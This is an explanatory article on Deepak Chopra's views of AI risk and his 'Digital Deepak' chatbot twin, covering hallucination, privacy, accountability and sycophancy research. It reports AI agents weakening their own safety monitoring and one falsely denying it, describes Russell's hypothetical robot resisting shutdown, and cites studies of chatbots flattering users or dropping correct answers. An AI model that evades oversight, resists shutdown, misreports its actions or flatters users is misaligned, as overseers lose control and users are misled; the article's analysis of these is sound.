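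Chopra agreed that people could use supercomputers for evil purposes, such as hacking the power grid, stealing identities or even setting off nuclear weapons. He called these acts extensions of "evil human intentions", as a gun is an extension of the intention to kill. He responded "hmm" to the idea that computers might one day follow their own agendas, then conceded that bad intentions and "sloppy controls" might be enough to make supercomputers "act as if they are independent".

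He concedes more here than he seems to notice. People can be careless with controls without any evil intention, and a machine that only acts as if it were independent can do as much damage as one that is. Chopra's reply also doesn't address the scientists' complaint that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks.

### Knives and "fanciful" threats

Over the next decade, Chopra kept comparing AI to a tool. In an essay from about 2017, he wrote that human nature "can run out of control more fatally than any robot or super computer", and in their essay he and Doraiswamy predicted that someone would almost certainly turn a supercomputer into a "super hacker". "Technology is neutral," he told SiliconANGLE in 2019, adding that people can use it to mess up an election or to heal the ecosystem. In *How do I stay spiritual in an increasingly technological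 world?*, the podcaster Jay Shetty recalls another version of the comparison, where AI is a knife that can hurt people in the wrong hands and save a life in a surgeon's.

He developed the comparison most fully in an op-ed with D. K. Matai, a supercomputing engineer who founded a risk consultancy in London. The op-ed seems to date from early 2023, because it mentions that Google and Bing were already in an "AI duel". Chopra and Matai compare AI to Stone Age flint blades, which people could use to prepare food or to kill in a fight. They write that the blade is neutral and that what AI does will likewise depend on the "level of consciousness" of its user, by which they seem to mean something like wisdom or self-awareness.

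Chopra and Matai then list the most alarming scenarios, in which AI takes over from its masters, pursues its own agendas, outsmarts humans, causes catastrophic harm or becomes so knowledgeable that cults worship it. They write that these threats "seem fanciful to us", but that some very smart people take them seriously, which they call the "necessary first step" toward dealing with them early. The two statements are compatible, since people can prepare for a threat they think is unlikely, but Chopra and Matai don't explain what should come next. AI worship, at least, was not fanciful, because Chopra had already written about Levandowski's AI church.

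They think the odds favour "Hybrid Intelligence", in which AI assists a human who still makes the decisions, as when a doctor uses an AI diagnosis. They expect this to make people smarter, with personal tutoring from preschool onward. Better-educated users might well spot more scams, one of the op-ed's concerns, but it is much less clear how tutoring would stop an AI system from pursuing its own agenda.

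### From "fanciful" to extinction

By 2024 Chopra sounded more alarmed. In Esquire Singapore's *What I've Learnt* (May 2024), he said "We are at a crossroads" and that one of the roads "leads to extinction". He was talking about scientific knowledge in general, but later in the interview he said that AI could heal the world or destroy it. He took comfort in the thought that people are intelligent enough to prevent the destruction, but added that "humans are crazy".

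Chopra put less emphasis on the dangers in an interview with CBS News later that year, saying that other people might prefer to focus on "doomsday scenarios" but he wanted to look at the positives. He was promoting a book about those positives at the time, so the change of tone may be weak evidence of what he believed.

Chopra's warnings became more specific in 2025. In March he told Corey Poirier, in *Exclusive Interview with Deepak Chopra*, that AI could either save humanity from extinction or cause it. In *We are 'sleepwalking' toward destruction*, a FOX 5 New York television interview about his AI twin, he used the sleepwalking image himself. That October he told Marr that destruction might come from experts using AI to interfere with pacemakers, poison food chains or make nuclear plants leak. Unless people raise their "emotional and spiritual experience of life", he said, "we are doomed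 to extinction."

Chopra went from smiling at the danger of AI to fearing that it could end the human race, but his account of where the danger comes from barely changed. He had already mentioned the power grid and nuclear weapons in his reply to Hawking, and in 2025 a person was still behind every attack he described.

His examples also fall short of extinction. Attacks on pacemakers would kill only people who have them, and a leaking nuclear plant can ruin a region, as Chernobyl did, without threatening the species. Poisoning food on a large scale could kill many more, but it is hard to see how it would reach everyone. Researchers who fear extinction from AI usually worry about engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control. Chopra and Matai had called AI escaping human control fanciful, and Chopra has not explained how his own examples could be as deadly.

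### Can AI do harm that nobody intends?

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. An aim in this sense needn't involve a feeling or a wish. A chess program aims at checkmate in that it keeps choosing moves that lead there against any opponent, even though it doesn't want to win.

Russell, one of the four scientists Chopra answered, warns of superintelligent machines with "imperfectly specified" objectives in his chapter of an essay collection edited by John Brockman. The chapter's title, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Russell's favourite illustration is a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a capable enough robot has a reason to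 prevent this, even though it has no fear of death and its task is harmless. On this account, a more capable machine is more dangerous because it will find more ways to reach the wrong goal.

Chopra describes a similar case in the Chopra Foundation's *If a Machine Could Make You Happy, Would You Do It?*, where he imagines technology that predicts and prevents bad moods. He worries that "improving" someone's mood might remove the benefits of anxiety, such as the "anxious searching" in which an artist frets over a painting until the answer comes. Suppose a kind-hearted engineer builds a device to keep its wearers calm, and the painters among them stop working out the problems in their paintings. The device would cause harm by doing exactly what the engineer asked, even though it isn't conscious and nobody had an evil intention.

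Events in 2026 made the question less theoretical. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). Days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026).

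These two cases fit Chopra's old phrase about acting "as if" independent well. His comparison with a gun is hard to apply to them, because a gun can't misread an order or disable its safety catch to carry on with a job. The cases are far less serious than human extinction, and they don't show that the agents had a lasting wish to escape. An agent that misreads an instruction may have no settled aim of its own.

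Chopra's best reply would be that people were still responsible. OpenAI's staff chose the training, the rewards and how much access the agents had, and they did so while racing other companies. If haste and greed led them to release agents they couldn't control, the fault lies in human nature, as he has always said. There is a lot of truth in this, since people decide whether a company gives its agents less access or tests them for longer.

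But the reply doesn't explain why the agents did something that nobody chose. People also designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which the wind tore apart in 1940. They didn't understand how its deck would behave in the wind, and more compassion wouldn't have helped them understand it. If "human intentions" also covers mistakes and ignorance, then Chopra's thesis is true of every accident involving something people built, and it no longer gives any reason to think that better intentions are the solution.

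Developers also can't fully control the result by choosing how to train an AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI safe, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "you don't get what you train for". He compares training to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for fatty food that helped them eat well. Once people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat badly. He expects AI that is helpful today to drift from its makers' goals in a similar way when it becomes more capable. The analogy is imperfect because engineers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, inspect a model and retrain it. But they have to notice the problem first, which is harder if the model falsely denies what it did.

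### A billion people

"Our emotional and spiritual evolution has not kept up with our technological evolution," Chopra told Marr, who reports that he considers it impossible to stop technological progress. Chopra therefore thinks spiritual growth has to speed up until it catches up. At a panel discussion in December 2023, he and the head of his foundation had also said that intention and love should guide new technologies, according to nft now's *Deepak Chopra on AI, Well-being and Web3* (2023).

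He wants to do this by reaching a "critical mass", by which he means a billion people working toward a more peaceful and joyful world, as he says in Mikhail (2024), *Wellness leader Deepak Chopra launched an AI digital twin*. Worth, a business magazine, traces the ambition to the Alliance for a New Humanity, an earlier organisation of his that brought together Nobel laureates and people from the United Nations. Chopra now hopes AI will spread the wisdom that saves humanity, although the same technology could destroy it. He told CBS News that AI is "the only way" to create such a critical mass.

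He doesn't explain why a billion people, about one in eight, would be enough. A billion committed people could change a great many elections and perhaps slow climate change. They would do much less to prevent the attacks he described to Marr, because a single expert can poison a food supply, and seven billion people would still be outside the critical mass. A kinder society would probably produce fewer attackers, but Chopra also says that technology is transforming the world within about 20 years, and he gives no reason to think that people's characters can change as fast.

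Chopra told Poirier that he had asked AI for all the ways to end wars and reverse climate change, and that its practical answers convinced him it could help create a better world. But governments have had long lists of ways to cut emissions for decades, and if human intentions are the real obstacle, as Chopra believes, another list won't change them.

OpenAI is also an awkward case for the remedy. Chopra's friend Sam Altman, who runs the company, meditates, yet its agents weakened their monitoring. This is weak evidence, since Altman is one person in a large company and doesn't train the models himself. But even if every engineer there meditated daily, they would still need a way to find out what an agent will do before they release it.

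Chopra doesn't call for a particular law, AI safety research or a pause in development in any of these interviews and essays, though he may have done so elsewhere. The closest he comes is the op-ed's advice to users to practise "vigilance and verification". Laws, safety research and a pause would fit his own diagnosis quite well, since laws exist partly because people can't rely on each other's intentions. Such measures can also work much faster than spiritual growth. After researchers found that hackers could reprogram some pacemakers, American regulators approved a software update in 2017 for about 465,000 of them. A pause is sometimes possible too. In 1974 biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. It might be much harder to get competing AI companies to do the same, but Chopra doesn't make that argument.

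Chopra's public statements about AI from 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the OpenAI incidents have changed his mind. *The final chapter is a career move* (Chopra, 2026), an essay that Fortune published on 30 September, discusses ageing, money and love to promote his new book, *Awakening in the Final Chapter*. He says that experience has a shelf life and tells readers to ask anyone who ran "a knowledge-work team the year before last", probably alluding to AI.

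## What is Digital Deepak, and what have its critics found?

Digital Deepak is an AI twin of Deepak Chopra, a chatbot that replies as if it were him, in a copy of his voice, drawing on his books and talks. Chopra hopes it will bring his advice to far more people than he could meet. He says it doesn't make things up, which is doubtful. Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps its users. Critics also object that no one is accountable for its advice, that it lets a guru's business run without his involvement, and that chatbots tend to flatter.

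### Four launches in six years

Chopra unveiled the first Digital Deepak in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. AI Foundation, the company that built it, wanted every person on Earth to have their own AI, according to its *We are Powering Digital Deepak, Dr. Chopra's Own AI* (2019). Scott Stein tried an early version for CNET and described it in *Deepak Chopra made a digital clone of himself*, which MaC Venture Capital reposted. An animated head on a phone asked how he felt. When Stein talked about stress at work, it suggested a meditation.

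Chopra, then 73, told Stein that he had made the twin because "the next chapter is physical death". He wanted it to carry on after him and "probably improve" on his work, since it would learn from every conversation. Rob Meadows, the company's technology chief, said instead that the twin would learn from users only what they wanted to know, and would take its answers from Chopra alone. Meadows's version is safer, because a twin that also took answers from users could repeat a stranger's beliefs in Chopra's voice.

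The app was free at first. AI Foundation's later store listing, *Digital Deepak*, offers unlimited access in Peru for 33.90 soles (roughly $10) a month and warns that the twin is "not a doctor (or a person)". In *Digital Deepak*, Edjlali (2023) describes paying for the app and finding it "a bit clunky".

Chopra presented a new digital twin at the Cannes advertising festival in June 2024. Twin Protocol built it with Cyberhuman.ai, a wellness company that Chopra co-founded, and Dectec, which was to supply a digital wallet for purchases (Twin Protocol, 2024). That December, Cyberhuman.ai promoted its own version (*DeepakChopra.AI Launches A Revolutionary AI-Powered Platform for Elevating Spiritual Intelligence*, 2024).

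| Launch | Version | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Digital Deepak, a phone app with an animated head | Free, later a paid plan |
| June 2024 | Digital Deepak, a website with text and audio replies | Free |
| December 2024 | DeepakChopra.AI, in a test version | $1 an hour to $6 a month |
| November 2025 | DeepakChopra.ai | 50 cents for 30 minutes, or $10 a month |

Bucar dates the paid service to 28 November 2025, but Prabhakaran had reported prices eleven months earlier, so the November release was probably more a change of terms than a new product. The hourly rate stayed the same, but the top monthly price rose by two-thirds.

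The twin was still running in late August 2026, when AP's *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) listed it among several gurus' chatbots. Chopra also includes it in a paid membership. The membership app's App Store listing, which has a 2026 copyright notice, advertises plans from $9.99 a month and "personalized guidance" through DeepakChopra.ai.

### How a twin answers in someone's voice

Chopra told Kawasaki that his twin is a "rag model". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to make a chatbot answer from a chosen set of documents. The companies haven't published the twin's design, but such a system usually works like this:

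1. Engineers cut the author's books and transcripts into short passages. A program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into a vector too, and looks for the passages that match it best. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, q·p / (|q||p|). It equals 1 when they point the same way and is close to 0 when they have little in common.
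3. The program pastes the best passages into a prompt, with an instruction to answer from them in the author's manner.
4. A language model writes the answer, and a cloned voice reads it aloud.

People have given conflicting accounts of how Chopra's twin works. CBS News reported that it "is not a large language model" and uses only what Chopra has said or written. Mikhail wrote that it was trained on Chopra's videos and more than 90 books. Twin Protocol, which built the 2024 version, called its technology generative AI and said the twin would at first draw on only "a subset" of the books.

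A language model almost certainly writes the twin's replies, because the twin answers new questions in English, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, which a program that only looked up Chopra's sentences could not do. Chopra's works also contain too little text to train a model to write this fluently. Ninety-five books of 70,000 words each come to fewer than seven million words, and even with thousands of video transcripts, the total would be far below the trillions of words used to train today's leading models. The twin's fluency must come mostly from text that other people wrote. If CBS meant that the twin runs on a small language model rather than a large one, its fluency would still come mostly from other people's text, and smaller models generally store less information and make more mistakes.

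### Does it hallucinate?

A chatbot hallucinates when it presents made-up information as fact. Chopra told Mikhail that his twin "doesn't hallucinate because it doesn't go to other search engines", and he repeated the claim to Kawasaki.

He has the cause wrong, because language models write by prediction and can make things up without searching the web. Supplying good passages reduces the errors, since the model has something accurate to paraphrase, but it doesn't eliminate them.

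Varun Magesh and colleagues measured this in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study of AI research tools for lawyers. The tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, search databases of real legal documents before they answer, which the sellers had advertised as a way to avoid invented citations. The researchers asked more than 200 legal questions and found that, depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the tool's claim.

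These percentages don't apply to Digital Deepak, because legal questions are harder than most questions about meditation and the researchers tested tools from 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then. But the twin can make the same kinds of mistakes. If a user asks whether meditation can replace blood-pressure tablets, the search might return a passage about stress in general, or the model might turn a cautious sentence of Chopra's into a promise. Even an answer faithful to Chopra would repeat any mistakes in his views, and doctors dispute some of his best-known medical ideas.

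Chopra also told Kawasaki that retrieval means the twin automatically deletes anything obsolete, but someone has to remove outdated passages or program the search to prefer newer ones. This matters because Chopra has been publishing since the 1980s. He added that after his death the twin could upgrade "whatever I've said" to a new level of understanding. The twin would then give advice in his voice that he never gave, which limiting it to his own work was supposed to prevent.

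The Self-Realization Fellowship in Los Angeles is being more careful with its plans for AI access to the teachings of its founder, Paramahansa Yogananda. Brother Govindananda, one of its monks, told AP that the order is taking its time because it wants safeguards against "hallucinating answers".

### A question about a deadline

Bloomberg's reporter told the 2024 twin about being stressed over a deadline. It advised taking deep breaths, breaking the task into smaller parts and meditating. The reporter then asked the real Chopra how to manage stress, and he suggested breathing exercises, yoga and walks outside. The reporter thought the two answers were similar and the twin's was "somewhat obvious".

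The twin passed, but the test was easy, because almost any chatbot would recommend deep breaths and smaller tasks, even without 95 books to draw on. Better questions would cover subjects on which Chopra disagrees with most advisers or has changed his mind.

Chopra told Kawasaki that the twin is more effective than he is and could have given the interview in his place. Research on other AI twins gives some reason for doubt. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares language-model twins with the people they imitate in preregistered studies and reports five systematic distortions. Those twins imitated survey participants, though. Chopra has left a much longer record of his opinions, so his twin may be more accurate, but one question from Bloomberg isn't enough to show that.

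### What does a digital guru owe its pupils?

Within days of the November 2025 launch, Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, asked the twin about spiritual practices and got what she calls generic responses about meditation and mindfulness. She then pointed out that gurus traditionally have obligations to their students, and asked what obligations the twin had to her. It replied that it was "not a guru in the traditional sense". She concluded that its only obligation was to make her feel good.

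Bucar next asked why she should follow the guidance of someone who had a relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. A US House of Representatives committee had just released documents from Epstein's estate showing that Chopra had been in friendly contact with him after his conviction. The twin mentioned "external affiliations or misunderstandings" and told her that what mattered was her own discernment and personal journey. When she asked whether Chopra's morality was irrelevant to his advice, it again referred her to her own "awareness and reflection".

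Bucar reads these answers as a refusal to accept responsibility. But a chatbot can't really accept responsibility, and an apology from it would have been an imitation. The reply about obligations also fits Chopra's teaching that the only real guru is oneself. Bucar also asked pointed questions, apparently in a single session.

The word "misunderstandings" is harder to excuse. If the twin used only Chopra's books and talks, it probably had no information about these contacts and should have said so. Either the model made up a vague defence of him, which would be a small hallucination of the kind Chopra says can't happen, or somebody had prepared one, which would mean the twin is also used for his public relations.

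The Justice Department released many more Epstein files in early 2026. Chopra publicly distanced himself from Epstein, denied taking part in any criminal or exploitative conduct and said he regretted the tone of some emails. Three spiritual-growth organisations, the Shift Network, the Association for Spiritual Integrity and Mindvalley, condemned his remarks or cancelled his appearances, according to Religion Watch's *Epstein scandals lead to New Age cancelling and calls for accountability* (2026). His digital twin doesn't depend on such organisations for a platform because it has its own website, and AP found it still in business six months later.

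### Nobody to complain to

Bucar's main criticism is that nobody takes responsibility if the twin gives dangerous advice to someone in crisis. Denominations can defrock clergy and ethics boards can investigate complaints, but she writes that the wellness industry has no licensing boards, ethics committees or complaint processes.

Deepak Chopra, LLC sells the membership app, so a customer at least knows which company to complain to, and consumer law applies to wellness companies as it does to others. But a customer would find it hard to prove that a conversation had caused harm. Neither of the 2024 press releases names anyone who checks the answers. AI Foundation was more open about this with the first app, telling users that its staff could review conversations to help when something went wrong.

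Such checking reduces privacy. Chopra told CBS that what users tell the twin stays anonymous and that nobody stores it. But he told Kawasaki that AI, after enough questions from a user, "actually knows more about you than you know about yourself", which it can't do without keeping some information. The privacy notice for the current membership app allows the company to collect "user content" and link it to a person's identity. That notice covers the whole app, including its community forum, and the twin may have stricter rules.

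### A guru's business without the guru

Lisa Braun Dubbels, who runs a publicity firm for spiritual teachers, makes the commercial criticism. Speaking tours, retreats and private sessions require the teacher to be there, so the teacher's time limits the income. Bucar quotes her as writing, "You don't need the guru when you can scale the guru's persona." A digital twin can also keep earning money after the teacher dies.

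Books do this too, and nobody thinks worse of an author for it. Chopra has also been open about his hope of remaining available after his death, telling Stein that his descendants would be able to talk to him five generations from now. He still takes part in the business himself. *Deepak Chopra Launches Official Membership Platform for Conscious Living* advertises live sessions with him, which suggests that customers still want the real Chopra.

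Digital Deepak's subscription is a better target for criticism than the idea of immortality. A pupil who became their own guru, as Chopra recommends, would presumably cancel, so the company earns more from pupils who don't. A human therapist who charges by the hour has a similar incentive, but is bound by a professional code and can lose their licence. Edjlali warned in 2023 that companies might design AI teachers to keep people dependent, though nothing shows that Chopra's company has done this with the twin.

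Chopra recommended digital twins to health coaches and teachers in his interview with the Institute for Integrative Nutrition. Others have adopted the model. The Indian guru Sadhguru has an app that answers from a database of his teachings, AP reports, and a Los Angeles company is helping him build a three-dimensional avatar. The company has shown a hologram of him at a festival, where people took selfies with it.

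### The chatbot that gave up photons

Bucar's last criticism is that chatbots flatter their users. In her test, the twin dodged questions rather than praising her, so Chopra's own use of AI is better evidence of flattery.

Chopra told Marr that he had argued to a chatbot that physical reality is a construct in consciousness. The chatbot disagreed and cited photons and neural networks as objective realities. Chopra replied that "even photons are human experiences" and asked how it knew that photons existed. According to Marr, it "immediately corrected itself". Marr calls the chatbot only "his AI", so it may have been the twin or a general chatbot.

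Chopra had only restated his metaphysics, without giving the chatbot any new evidence. It could have explained the arguments on both sides and left the matter open. Marr doesn't print the exchange, so the chatbot may have conceded less than he suggests. But if Marr's summary is right, Chopra learned nothing about photons from the chatbot's agreement.

His sample prompt about life after death also invites agreement, since it opens with his own belief. In the same interview, he said that users can learn to coach AI to augment their views. But the prompt also asks for a summary of "the views", and he mentions Nietzsche, who did not believe in an afterlife, among the thinkers it brings in. He also told Kawasaki that a user can train a chatbot to debate well. A user who asked it to keep disagreeing until someone produced evidence would have a more useful partner than the one Chopra describes to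 Marr.

In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues measured how often chatbots give way like this. They asked three leading models questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged the answers. The models changed their answers to suit the user in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, but in about 15% of all cases a model changed a right answer to a wrong one. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may give way less often.

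Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice, which is closer to what the twin offers, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026). The eleven models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

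That last result makes praise from users hard to interpret. In *Get your free appointment with Deepak Chopra's AI twin* (2024), A Lotus in the Mud's reviewer compared the twin to a "private, cozy therapy session" and found its answers full of hope. The twin may have helped, but people in Cheng's experiments also liked the chatbots that made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Neither study tested Digital Deepak, and a twin that sticks closely to Chopra's writings might flatter less than a general chatbot.

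Flattery can also be dangerous. Bucar cites Rolling Stone's reporting on a man who came to believe that ChatGPT had told him he was "chosen to save humanity". *Can an AI pastor be a true spiritual guide?* (Bucar, 2026) discusses a Florida pastor who said he almost died from listening to a chatbot. Both cases involved chatbots other than Digital Deepak, and they don't show how often such harm occurs.

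### Fifty cents and four languages

The strongest figures in the twin's favour come from Bucar herself, who puts a meditation teacher at $300 an hour and a weekend retreat at $3,000, while the twin costs a dollar an hour. For people who would never pay for a teacher, the realistic alternative is a book or nothing. Unlike a book, the twin can answer their questions at any hour.

Chopra told Bloomberg that translation had often been a problem on a trip to Lima, until people there could put questions to the twin and hear its answers in Spanish. This is an advantage over his books, which readers who don't know English can use only in translation.

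Human gurus can also be worse than a chatbot. Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, told AP that her family turned to a well-known guru after her 27-year-old niece died in a car crash. He told the niece's mother that the death was the work of karma and an opportunity to connect with her inner nature. The family found it easier to talk to ChatGPT, which didn't judge them. They have since found a compassionate guru, but he has limited time.

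Chopra's most ambitious argument is that AI is "the only way" to make up for America's shortage of mental health providers. The shortage is real, and a chatbot can help some patients. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot in a randomized trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressed users' symptoms had fallen by 51% on average, much more than in the group waiting for access. But the researchers had built Therabot for treatment, using conversations based on established therapies, and they monitored its messages for signs of danger. Its success is not evidence that a chatbot based on a spiritual teacher's books would treat depression.

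No published trial appears to have tested what any version of Digital Deepak does for its users. The company could run one fairly cheaply by giving half of its new members the twin and the other half Chopra's recorded meditations for their first two months, then comparing the two groups' stress and sleep.
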